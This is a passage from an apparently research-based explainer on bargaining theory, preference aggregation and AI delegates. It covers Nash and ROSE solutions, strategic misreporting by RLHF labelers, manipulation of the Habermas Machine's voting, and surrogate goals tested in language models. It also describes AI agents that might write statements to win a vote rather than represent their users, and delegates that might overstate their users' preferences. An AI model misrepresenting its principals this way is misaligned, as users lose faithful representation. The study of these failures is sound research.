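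The parties that care least about escaping the default gain that influence, much as Ana gained from a good fallback. In a large group, the effect can be extreme. Suppose 99 people prefer future A and one person, Carla, prefers future B. Carla is content with the default. For her, A is no better than the default, but B is. Each of the others gains 1 unit more from A than from B. If the aggregator can choose a lottery between the two futures, the Nash solution gives B these chances:

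| Gain to each of the 99 from A | Gain to each of the 99 from B | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 50 | 49 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 100% |

In the first row, Carla has a hundredth of the influence, in proportion to her numbers. In the last row, she gets her way completely because the others dread the default so much that the difference between A and B hardly affects their gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition under which a theory with very low probability wins in this way. They conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than the usual approach but is not immune to it.

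Carla could also lie. Suppose the others gain 10 from A and 9 from B, while she gains 1 from A and 2 from B. If she reports this truthfully, B has no chance of being chosen, but if she claims that A does nothing for her, B's chance rises to 10%. An aggregator would find this lie very hard to catch, because nobody can produce a written offer that proves how much they like the present state of the world.

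If an aggregator must guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than under the default, a party that prefers the default to every alternative can block any agreement. For example, if the default is that humanity has no future, people who think it wrong to create new lives might reject every other option. Among billions of people, someone will probably object to any given change, so a literal guarantee may leave the aggregator with no alternative it can choose.

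### Can a different default or a wider bargain help?

One blunt response is to exclude obstinate minorities. This would restore the majority's choice in Carla's case, but it gives up the guarantee that made the Nash solution attractive. It also requires someone to decide who is obstinate, and Carla's reports are the same whether she is truly content or only pretending. If the rule excluded people whose reported gains fell below some threshold, a liar would report gains just above it, and honest people who are satisfied with their lives would lose their say.

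A more promising reply is to bargain over every issue at once, because someone who is content with the default on one issue may want change on another. In a test case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally likely. Under the first, preventing extinction matters a great deal, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters a great deal, and helping homeless people is slightly better than working to prevent extinction.

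If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average to both theories on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction, which is worth 9 to both. Combining the issues produces a large gain when the parties care about different things.

In the same example, the result depends on which choices Jenny combines, and nobody can combine every choice they will ever make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, and tentatively prefer a version of the usual approach. An AI developer who included only some issues in the bargaining would influence the outcome by choosing them. Combining issues also doesn't reduce the advantage of a party that is content with the default on all of them.

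Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a hopeful example of such a trade in the far future, with environmentalists keeping the Earth and utilitarians spreading joy to distant galaxies. It also describes two obstacles: groups that always want more resources, however many they have, may find little to trade, and some groups may threaten to create things that others consider terrible unless they receive a larger share.

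One could also look for a more neutral default. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider giving each party the worst result it could get from any available option. They test the idea with a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a theory that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. His applications are worth the following to the two theories:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
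|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory favours the rat experiments. If Abdullah ignores them, the default is 10 for the first theory and 0 for the second, and with equal weights he should fund the disease project. If he includes them, the default for the first theory drops to −50 and the Nash solution switches to cash. So an applicant could change the result by submitting a terrible proposal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by calculating the default only from options on the Pareto frontier. That excludes the rat experiments, but some options that are good for one party and terrible for another can remain.

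Another possible default gives each group its own share of a budget to spend as it likes. This seems fair, but groups with specialized interests may all prefer their own share to any joint plan, leaving nothing to bargain over. Separate spending may be right for a charity budget, but a single chatbot cannot easily be divided this way.

The simplest solution is to drop the default. Everyone rates each option from 1 to 10, and the aggregator picks the option with the largest product of ratings. Anyone can now end up worse off than under the status quo. Multiplying the ratings protects people who would do badly under an option, so it also rewards people who pretend they would. Suppose four people rate option X at 8 and option Y at 5, while a fifth rates them at 4 and 9. X wins by 16,384 to 5,625. If the fifth person instead rates X at 1 and Y at 10, Y wins by 6,250 to 4,096. Adding the ratings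 would still select X, by 33 to 30.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Most AI training does not use a Nash product, but the way it combines people's judgements can also reward exaggeration. Suppose five people are asked how many words of warning a chatbot should attach to medical advice. Their honest answers are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. The average and the median (the middle answer) are both 50.

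| What the fifth person reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (honest) | 50 | 50 |
| 130 | 60 | 50 |
| 230 | 80 | 50 |

Under the average, the fifth person can get exactly 80 words by claiming to want 230. Under the median, any report of 50 or more leaves the result at 50, and a lower report moves it further from 80. The same reasoning applies to the others, so nobody gains by lying. Exaggerating has no effect because the median depends only on which side of the middle each person is on, and exaggerating leaves them on the same side.

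A drawback of the median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If three people want 20 words of warnings and two want 80, the median is 20 and the average is 44. The median would still be 20 if the two had a serious illness that made the warnings important to them and the other three hardly cared. John wants an aggregator that responds to the strength of everyone's values, but the median resists exaggeration because it doesn't respond to that strength.

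### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labelers compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that when labelers disagree for reasons missing from the system's data, pooling their comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. A labeler can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

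*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeler can manipulate a method that adds up everyone's estimated utilities. In a version of the paper's example, one labeler cares only about detail and another only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeler's true utility then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

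The damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single labeler claims to care intensely about a quality that matters to nobody. The system then chooses an answer full of that quality, which helps the liar slightly but loses the group nearly all the benefit it could have had. This is a worst case, but it shows that honest labelers do not always dilute a dishonest labeler's influence.

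Completely preventing labelers from gaining by lying can also greatly reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that does so with k labelers can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which any voting rule with at least three possible winners is either open to manipulation or always picks the favourite of one fixed voter. Suppose one answer is worth almost 1 to each of five labelers. A rule that always follows the first labeler might choose a different answer, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, for a total of 1 instead of nearly 5.

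Their alternative, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the value that best fits the data.) It works as follows:

1. For each labeler, the method estimates how much weight they put on each quality of an answer, and the range of weights consistent with their comparisons.
2. For each quality, it takes the median of the labelers' weights.
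3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

If the method had everyone's exact reported weights, no labeler could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them, a labeler can sometimes gain by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Quadrupling the comparisons per labeler halves the limit.

The loss in total utility has two parts. One shrinks as more labelers take part. The other comes from errors in estimating their weights, and its upper limit grows with the number of labelers unless each of them also makes more comparisons. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this limit the same. Collecting that much data from every individual could be expensive for developers.

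These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Utility must be a weighted sum of known qualities, and the system must be able to adjust each quality without affecting the others. A chatbot often can't do this, because more detail usually makes an answer longer. The method also comes close to the highest total utility only if the median weight is close to the average. Suppose 70% of labelers mildly dislike a quality, with a weight of −1, and 30% strongly like it, with a weight of 4. The average is 0.5, so including the quality would raise total utility. The median is −1, so the method leaves it out, and recruiting more labelers with the same split of views would not change that.

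*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general way to recognize a truthful rule. Such a rule in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on what others report, then picks that person's favourite from it. In the medical warnings example, the other four answers limit the fifth person to a median between 40 and 50. An honest report of 80 gets them 50, the option closest to their view.

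They propose two rules of this kind for AI. One holds a separate vote on each choice the system will face, counting which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. The other picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Both rules remove the reward for exaggeration, and both choose everyone's favourite if all participants agree. But a vote can let two people with a slight preference defeat a third who cares a great deal, and random selection can pass over a compromise that everyone likes almost as much as their favourite. The analysis assumes the developer already knows what preferences each person is reporting, so it leaves out the estimation problem that Kleine Buening and colleagues tackle.

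These results show what labelers could gain by lying, but they don't measure how often labelers lie. Paid labelers may care little about how the finished model behaves, while an organized group of users could care a great deal. Carelessness may be a bigger problem than strategic lying. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement about whether content was harmful. The median method assumes that each labeler has stable preferences to report or misreport. If labelers improvise many of their answers, a developer will also find it harder to tell a lie from a passing opinion.

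### The Habermas Machine

A different kind of aggregator works with written opinions. In 2024, researchers led by Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that helps groups find common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
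2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or several of the top statements.
5. Participants rank the statements they see and criticize the winning one. The system then drafts revised statements and repeats the process.

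In the 2024 experiments, with groups of up to five people in the UK, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques it gave minority views more weight than that. This could reward people who keep objecting, although the finding does not show that anyone objected insincerely.

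The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one by majority wins. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, so that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. With three statements, the method then ignores the narrowest of these majorities. Tessler and colleagues used rankings instead of adding up utilities partly because a participant could distort a sum by greatly overstating how much they like or dislike a statement.

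Rankings prevent that kind of exaggeration, but people can still gain by ranking dishonestly. Suppose seven people rank three statements as follows:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Y | X | Z |
| 1 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

X beats both Y and Z by four votes to three, so it wins. If the two people in the first row pretend that X is their last choice, Z beats X by five to two, and Y still beats Z by five to two. The majorities then form a cycle. The narrowest is X's four-to-three win over Y, so Y wins. The two people get Y, their favourite, by pretending that they find X unacceptable, when it is a compromise they would have accepted.

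In the Habermas Machine, people who wanted to misrepresent their views would have to do so partly through their written opinions, since a model predicts the first rankings. This would make lying harder to plan, but it would also give liars another way to influence the result, because opinions affect which statements the system drafts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere opinions. They expect that some people could learn to manipulate it through repeated use, and they call for red teaming, in which testers try to do so.

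*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people discussed how to divide real money between charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly improve consensus, and the researchers found measurable steering. Participants still preferred the facilitated discussions, mainly because they seemed more inclusive. Participation was in fact no more equal, so people's satisfaction with an aggregator is poor evidence that nobody has dominated it.

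*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests manipulation more directly, with AI models as the voters. Its elections are small enough for a program to check every ballot a model could cast and see whether lying would have helped. Researchers could use the same approach on the Habermas Machine's voting stage, but the opinions people write for it would be much harder to test, because nobody can list everything a person might write.

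AI agents already vote on people's behalf in Habermolt, a public platform partly modelled on the Habermas Machine. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, and ranks statements that it and other agents have proposed (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). The Schulze method then picks a winner from these rankings. Agents could therefore write statements to win rather than to represent their users.

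Low and colleagues compared this arrangement with nine alternatives, using material from ten of the platform's discussions. Two AI judges rated its winning statements the most representative, so letting the same agents write and vote did not cause the harm the researchers had expected. But the researchers did not test agents instructed to manipulate the vote.

Users are supposed to correct an agent that misrepresents them, but they rarely do. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. If an agent presents a mild preference as a firm demand, as some delegates did in the bargaining experiments, its user will probably never notice.

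## Rules that do not pay for threats

One axiom behind the CoCo value is that gaining a new action never lowers a player's payoff, even if that action is a way to hurt someone. The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with the others, so a rule that doesn't reward threats has to drop or restrict it.

Suppose Ana owns an empty building next to Ben's restaurant and has to choose a tenant. Ben has no say in the choice, but he can pay her to pick one he likes.

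| Tenant | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Theatre | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Scrapyard | 20 | −100 | −80 |

The theatre gives Ana and Ben the highest combined payoff, 70. But the scrapyard would leave Ana 120 ahead of Ben, so the CoCo value gives her half of 70 plus half of 120, or 95, and leaves him with −25. Ben pays her 65 to choose the theatre and ends up worse off than if she had rented the building to the gym. If the scrapyard would instead cost him 200, the values become 145 and −75.

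The axiom produces this result as follows. If the scrapyard is the only tenant Ana can find, and Ben has a button that gives them both their CoCo payoffs, he presses it because −25 is better than −100. If the gym and the theatre then apply too, the axiom implies that having more choice can't leave Ana with less than 95. A further axiom then lets us remove the button.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor argues that this reasoning goes wrong when the other tenants apply. Ben might well pay a lot to someone whom bad luck had left with only a scrapyard, but that gives him no reason to pay the same to someone who could have chosen the gym. Diffractor compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If Ana's car came without a steering wheel, Ben has to swerve. If it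 has one, he can fairly ask her to swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes her worse off.

### Fallbacks that each side would choose for itself

Diffractor's first fix still splits the surplus evenly but changes the disagreement point. Each party's fallback must be its own best response to what the other would do, so neither can choose an act just because the other fears it. Ana would choose the gym if talks failed, so the fallbacks are 41 for her and 0 for Ben. The surplus is 29, and splitting it evenly gives Ana 55.5 and Ben 14.5. In the earlier dispute with a lawsuit and a complaint, the split would return to 50 each.

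When both parties can act, Diffractor suggests using a correlated equilibrium. Each party gets a recommended action from a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, which are the special case without a shared signal.

The flaw is that a game can have many such fallbacks. In the earlier game, where Ana and Ben could each commit to 70 or stay flexible, one equilibrium is for Ana alone to commit, so that she gets 70 and Ben gets 30. Others are for Ben alone to commit, or for them to toss a coin to decide who does. Each divides the full 100 units, leaving no surplus to split, so the choice of fallback settles the whole dispute. Diffractor acknowledges having no principled way to choose among the fallbacks.

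The settlement can also jump when preferences barely change. If the scrapyard would pay Ana 41.01 instead of 20, slightly more than the gym, it becomes her honest fallback. Her share then rises from 55.5 to about 105.5, while Ben's falls from 14.5 to about −35.5. To get the larger share, Ana would only have to persuade the arbitrator that she slightly prefers the scrapyard to the gym.

Using what really happens when talks fail might avoid these problems, but nobody observes the outcome of conflicts that people avoid, as a comment on Diffractor's essay points out.

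### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. When only Ana can act and Ben can only pay, it works like this:

1. Find the most Ana could get by suiting herself. This is 41, from the gym.
2. Find the largest total available. This is 70, from the theatre.
3. Ben pays Ana just enough to make the theatre as good for her as the gym, which is 11.
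4. Ana ends up with 41 and Ben with 29.

The scrapyard plays no part in this calculation, so making it worse for Ben changes nothing:

| Rule | Ana and Ben, if the scrapyard costs him 100 | Ana and Ben, if it costs him 200 |
|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | 95, −25 | 145, −75 |
| Equilibrium fallback | 55.5, 14.5 | 55.5, 14.5 |
| ROSE value | 41, 29 | 41, 29 |

In this simple setting, Diffractor proves that no other rule meets five conditions. Nobody gets less than they could secure alone, and the parties waste nothing. Adding an option that merely duplicates existing ones has no effect, and neither does giving Ana a free power to destroy payoffs. Finally, extra options never hurt Ana. This last condition is a limited version of the rejected axiom, and is easier to accept here because Ben has no actions of his own except paying. With the numbers above, the proof goes as follows:

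1. Suppose at first that Ana can only choose the theatre or press a button that gives her 41 and Ben 29. She can secure 41 by pressing it, and Ben can secure 29 by refusing to pay her anything. These amounts add up to 70, the most available, so they must be the settlement.
2. Give Ana the power to destroy any part of either person's payoff at no cost. By assumption, the settlement stays the same.
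3. Add the gym and the scrapyard. Ana could already produce their payoffs by pressing the button and destroying something, so they change nothing.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. Having fewer options can't raise Ana's payoff above 41, and she can still get 41 from the gym. She therefore gets 41, and Ben gets the other 29.

If both parties can act, the rule imagines a coin toss for who moves first. The one who wins it commits to an act and pays the other just enough to cooperate. Let E₁ be the most party 1 could keep this way. To find it, take each act open to party 1, work out the largest total that party 2's response could produce, and subtract the most that party 2 could get by responding selfishly. E₁ is the largest of these differences. E₂ is the same for party 2, and M is the largest total available overall. The party that moves second gets whatever remains of M, so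 on average party 1 receives

M/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2

and party 2 receives M/2 + (E₂ − E₁)/2.

We can try this on the two hot-dog vendors from earlier, where Ana earns 3 dollars per customer and Ben earns 1. The best plan is for Ana to go to the beach and Ben to the airport, which earns them 680 dollars in total.

- If Ana moves first, she commits to the beach. Ben would earn 100 there too, or 80 at the airport, so she pays him 20 to go to the airport. She keeps 580 and he has 100.
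- If Ben moves first, he commits to the beach. Ana would earn 300 by joining him, or 240 at the airport. With her at the airport he earns 200, so he could pay her 60 to go there and keep 140. Ana, moving second, proposes the best plan instead and guarantees him that 140. She keeps 540.

On average, Ana gets 560 and Ben gets 120. The CoCo value gave them 440 and 240.

Under this formula, a player gains nothing from being able to destroy another player's payoff at no cost to herself. If Ana could burn 40 dollars of Ben's money whatever he did, the largest total and his best selfish payoff would both fall by 40, and the difference between them would not change. But Ben also loses half his payoff in the vendor example, although selling at the beach is ordinary competition, not a threat. The ROSE value pays him mainly for what he gives up by leaving, and much less for the customers he would have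 taken from Ana. Someone who thinks a competitor deserves to benefit from his ability to take a rival's customers will find this too harsh.

### What the ROSE value still gets wrong

The proof of uniqueness covers only the case where one party acts and the other pays. When both can act, Diffractor's proof relies on axioms that are less obvious, and Diffractor does not find it entirely satisfying.

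A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions when the parties cannot pay each other. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which to choose, and expects each round to leave less in dispute, but has not proved this. All the solutions are better for both parties than tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome.

The 100 units in the frozen account have only one solution. The fallbacks matter there only because they limit how much each side could demand before the other walked away. If only the money in the account can change hands, Ana's threat to cost Ben 40 cannot raise the most she could demand, which is already 100, so they still get 50 each. The same threat gave her 70 under the Nash solution and about 58 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. But she can still raise her share to 70 by claiming, even falsely, that someone has offered her 40, because Ben can then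 demand no more than 60.

The ROSE value also still rewards some threats. Suppose Ben can move his restaurant to a new site, which is worth 50 to him and nothing to Ana, or stay in a building she owns, which is worth 10 to him and 30 to her in rent. He would move, and the ROSE value gives him 50 and her nothing. Now suppose Ana finds a free way to ruin the new site but nothing else. By committing to ruin it, she could make Ben stay and collect her 30 in rent. The ROSE value now gives her 15 and Ben 35, so he pays her 15 to leave the site alone. He would pay the same amount whether ruining the site would cost him 50 or 1,000. A conditional threat therefore earns Ana an amount proportional to what she could gain by it, and she gets nothing extra for making it more harmful to Ben.

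The rule can also create the opposite problem by underpaying people who have already done useful work. Suppose a baker has spent a dollar on ingredients and can either give a customer the loaf or throw it away. The baker gains nothing by throwing it away, so the customer need pay only a cent. The two could avoid this by agreeing on a price before the baking starts, when the baker can still save the dollar. An arbitrator who steps in only after one side has invested would have to count that investment, or people would stop making such investments.

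### Refusing just often enough

An arbitrator can impose a formula, but in direct talks Ben has to respond to whatever Ana demands. Suppose she proposes to keep 70 of the 100 in the account, and he can only accept or refuse. He thinks 50 each is fair. If he always accepts such offers, she will keep making them. If he always refuses, she gains nothing by being greedy, but he gets nothing either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed accepting an unfair offer only some of the time. Ben divides what he thinks is Ana's fair share by the share she wants to keep, and accepts with a probability slightly below the result. If Ana wants to keep 70 and Ben thinks 50 is fair, the result is 5/7, or about 71%, so he might accept 70% of the time. Ana then gets 49 on average, 1 less than if she had made a fair offer.

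| Ana tries to keep | Ben accepts just under | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | always accepts | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | just under 50 | about 33 |
| 70 | 71% | just under 50 | about 21 |
| 90 | 56% | just under 50 | about 6 |

The same approach works against threats. If Ana responds to a refusal by filing the lawsuit that costs her 10, Ben can accept her demand for 70 just under 75% of the time and still make the demand unprofitable. In general, if failure costs her c and she wants to keep k, his acceptance rate must stay below (50 + c)/(k + c). The more it would cost her to carry out a threat, the less often Ben has to refuse. But each refusal now costs him 40 as well as his share of the account.

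The method's weak point is that Ben's policy must be as credible as a threat, even though refusing only hurts him once Ana has demanded 70. Ana can also try to commit first and ignore his policy, and a formula for how often to refuse does not determine who commits first.

Ben also has to make his refusals final. If he judges each new offer separately, Ana could first try to keep 90, which works about 56% of the time, and offer an even split if he refuses. That would give her about 72 on average. But if he never considers a second offer, he will miss deals when Ana has a good reason to come back, such as learning that her outside offer is worthless.

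When honest parties disagree about what is fair, this method leads to agreement more often than outright refusal does. In the earlier example, Ana's AI insisted on her Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 62.5 and Ben's on his Nash share of 50, and they fought. If Ben's AI follows the new rule, it accepts Ana's proposal just under 80% of the time. Talks still fail about one time in five, although neither side is trying to cheat, and Ben gets only about 30 on average.

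Small disagreements therefore cause few deals to fail, but large ones cause many. If Ana sincerely believed that she deserved 90, almost half their deals would fail. Ben could reduce the losses by moving his idea of fairness towards hers after each failure, but then she could gain by pretending to have extreme views. In disputes with many issues and no obvious even split, honest differences might be large enough for the method to lose nearly as many deals as never giving in.

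### Making failed talks less destructive

Some talks will fail under any of these approaches, so the parties could try to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they were going to use. They can make such a change without agreeing on a fair split. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two sides that would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have, without the deaths.

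The parties can build such an improvement with a token game, in which they choose labels that stand for their original moves. They commit in advance to an outcome for each combination of labels, and each outcome must be at least as good for both parties as the corresponding outcome of the original game. If the new game has the same strategic structure, they should choose labels just as they would have chosen moves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies versions that rely on promises outsiders can check afterwards, as a court would need to do to enforce them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) examines what more the parties could achieve if they could also burn money, pay each other, or sign something like an insurance contract with an outsider.

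A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares adding such a goal to setting up a honeypot, a decoy that draws attacks away from the real target.

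Suppose Ben's AI delegate expects Ana to threaten him with the lawsuit that costs her 10 and him 40. Ben trains the delegate to treat her burning 10 units of her own money as exactly as bad as the lawsuit. Ana can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the delegate gives in, she gets 65, the same as she would have got by threatening to sue. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses 10, as she would by suing, but Ben loses nothing.

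Ana's reward for making threats therefore stays the same, and only the damage to Ben disappears. The change is designed this way so that Ana has no reason to resist it, as she would if Ben committed never to give in. Nobody has to work out how strong her position is, either.

The substitute threat has to cost Ana about as much as the original. According to *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), a surrogate goal weakens the threatened party if the new threat is cheaper to carry out. By the earlier fallback formula, if Ana had to burn only 5 units to upset the delegate as much as the lawsuit would, her share would rise from 65 to 67.5. But if the costs are equal, she has no reason to switch to the harmless threat. Ben could give her one by making his delegate slightly less willing to give in to the threat of a lawsuit, though if Ana doesn't understand the arrangement, this makes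 a lawsuit more likely.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Ana also has to believe that the delegate really cares about the burned money. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic question of whether a language model can be made to respond as if it cared. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the matching version, it threatens to burn the same amount.

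They compared how often a model gave in to each version, using four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the decision never saw that the original threat was harmless.
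- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure both nearly matched the model's ordinary responses, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's behaviour by at most about 1–5%. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%, so a fine-tuned delegate might spend its owner's resources to stop other people's money from burning.

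Oesterheld and colleagues ran these tests on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some of the models gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. Newer models may reason better about this, but they would still have to convince a threatener. The three-step procedure seems especially hard to make convincing, because Ben could switch it off after Ana had agreed to threaten the decoy. The tests didn't include a threatener who could choose which threat to make.

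### When each side would agree to renegotiate

Two parties can fail to make a change that would benefit them both because they can't agree on which change to make. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their owners, Ana and Ben. One time slot is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, another is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and Ana and Ben both get nothing. Renegotiating could benefit them both, but the assistants might clash again over which slot to choose.

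DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would clash, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and a shared rule picks one on both lists. A program's list can depend on how the other program makes its list, so Ana can offer a modest outcome to a program that would otherwise leave her with nothing, without offering it to one that would have given her more.

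The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, each side can add some of these modest outcomes to its list without lowering its expected payoff. If both do so, each is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get from any agreement on the Pareto frontier. They call this pair of lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. For the two assistants, it is 1 each, so the meeting takes place.

Each side can safely offer this much because it gives the other no more than the other would get by conceding completely. If Ana offered Ben more than that after a clash, he would have a reason to cause one.

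The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Both sides can commit to programs and read each other's code.
- Each knows what every outcome is worth to the other.
- Each is certain that the other's program won't respond by bargaining harder because it is willing to renegotiate, or because it has added these outcomes to its list.
- When two programs look equally good, each side picks the one that is more willing to renegotiate.
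- The shared rule never makes anyone worse off when the lists gain only outcomes that both prefer to the existing choice.

The players do not have to predict each other's programs correctly, so the result is stronger than one that assumes an equilibrium. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three researchers worked, now has doubts about the condition that rules out harder bargaining. In a 2026 research agenda, it reports an objection by Lukas Finnveden that a program that always offers a safe fallback leaves its opponent little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint may solve the problem, but nobody has yet formally confirmed that it does.

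The guarantee is also weak in ordinary disputes. An agreement that gives Ana all 100 units and Ben nothing lies on the Pareto frontier, as does the reverse. The Pareto meet minimum for the frozen account is therefore zero each, which is what they get if talks fail. The guarantee would help only if failure left them with less than zero. If Ana sued and Ben complained to her professional body, they would end up with −35 and −45, and renegotiation could bring them both back to at least zero. This makes the method more useful when failed talks could lead to serious harm, as in a war.

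### Cheaper failure and higher demands

People may take more risks when they expect failure to hurt less, as insured people sometimes do. In the balanced equilibrium of the earlier game of commitments, Ana and Ben each committed 40% of the time and got 42 on average. Suppose a mediator arranges for them to get 20 each, instead of nothing, if both commit. Committing is now less dangerous, so each does it two thirds of the time. Both commit in 44% of disputes instead of 16%, and the average each gets falls to about 36.7.

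By softening the worst outcome, the mediator has made both parties worse off. If they had kept committing 40% of the time, each would have gained, averaging 45.2. A safe Pareto improvement therefore has to make failure less harmful while the parties keep bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. The mediator's change doesn't meet this condition because it improves only one cell of the payoff table, which alters the parties' incentives.

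A surrogate goal is meant to pass the test because Ben's delegate still fears the substitute threat as much as the real one. But Ben himself fears the substitute less, and he may choose the delegate's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that people would agree to such arrangements only if taking part didn't encourage the other side to ask for more. It suggests two possible ways to test this: checking whether Ana's demand depends on Ben actually taking part, and checking whether it depends on her expecting him to.

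A program could easily pass the test of actual participation and fail the test of expectation. Suppose Ana's program demands 80 whether or not Ben's accepts renegotiation, so it passes the first test. If she would have chosen 60 without expecting renegotiation to limit her losses from a failed bargain, the arrangement has still raised her demand, and Ben can't see this in her code. Researchers have not settled which test people would need to apply, or measured how much real bargainers raise their demands when failing to agree does them less harm.

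It may help if Ben gives his delegate a surrogate goal before letting it set its own demands, because the delegate will then still fear the threats those demands might provoke. If he instead fixes the demands himself and adds the surrogate goal later, he chooses them knowing that he will be protected. Even with the right order, he may have made other decisions years earlier, such as how to train the delegate, because he expected this protection.

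## Rules that make honest reporting the best choice

Under the ROSE value, Ana gains nothing by making a threat more harmful, but the arbitrator must know what every outcome is worth to her and Ben. If the arbitrator has to ask them, each may gain by lying, as under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Final-offer arbitration makes large exaggerations risky, and taking the median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate when a group is choosing a single number. Truthful mechanisms also exist for sales and for dividing goods, but some block deals that would benefit both sides, and others throw away part of what the parties are sharing.

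### A sale with two secret values

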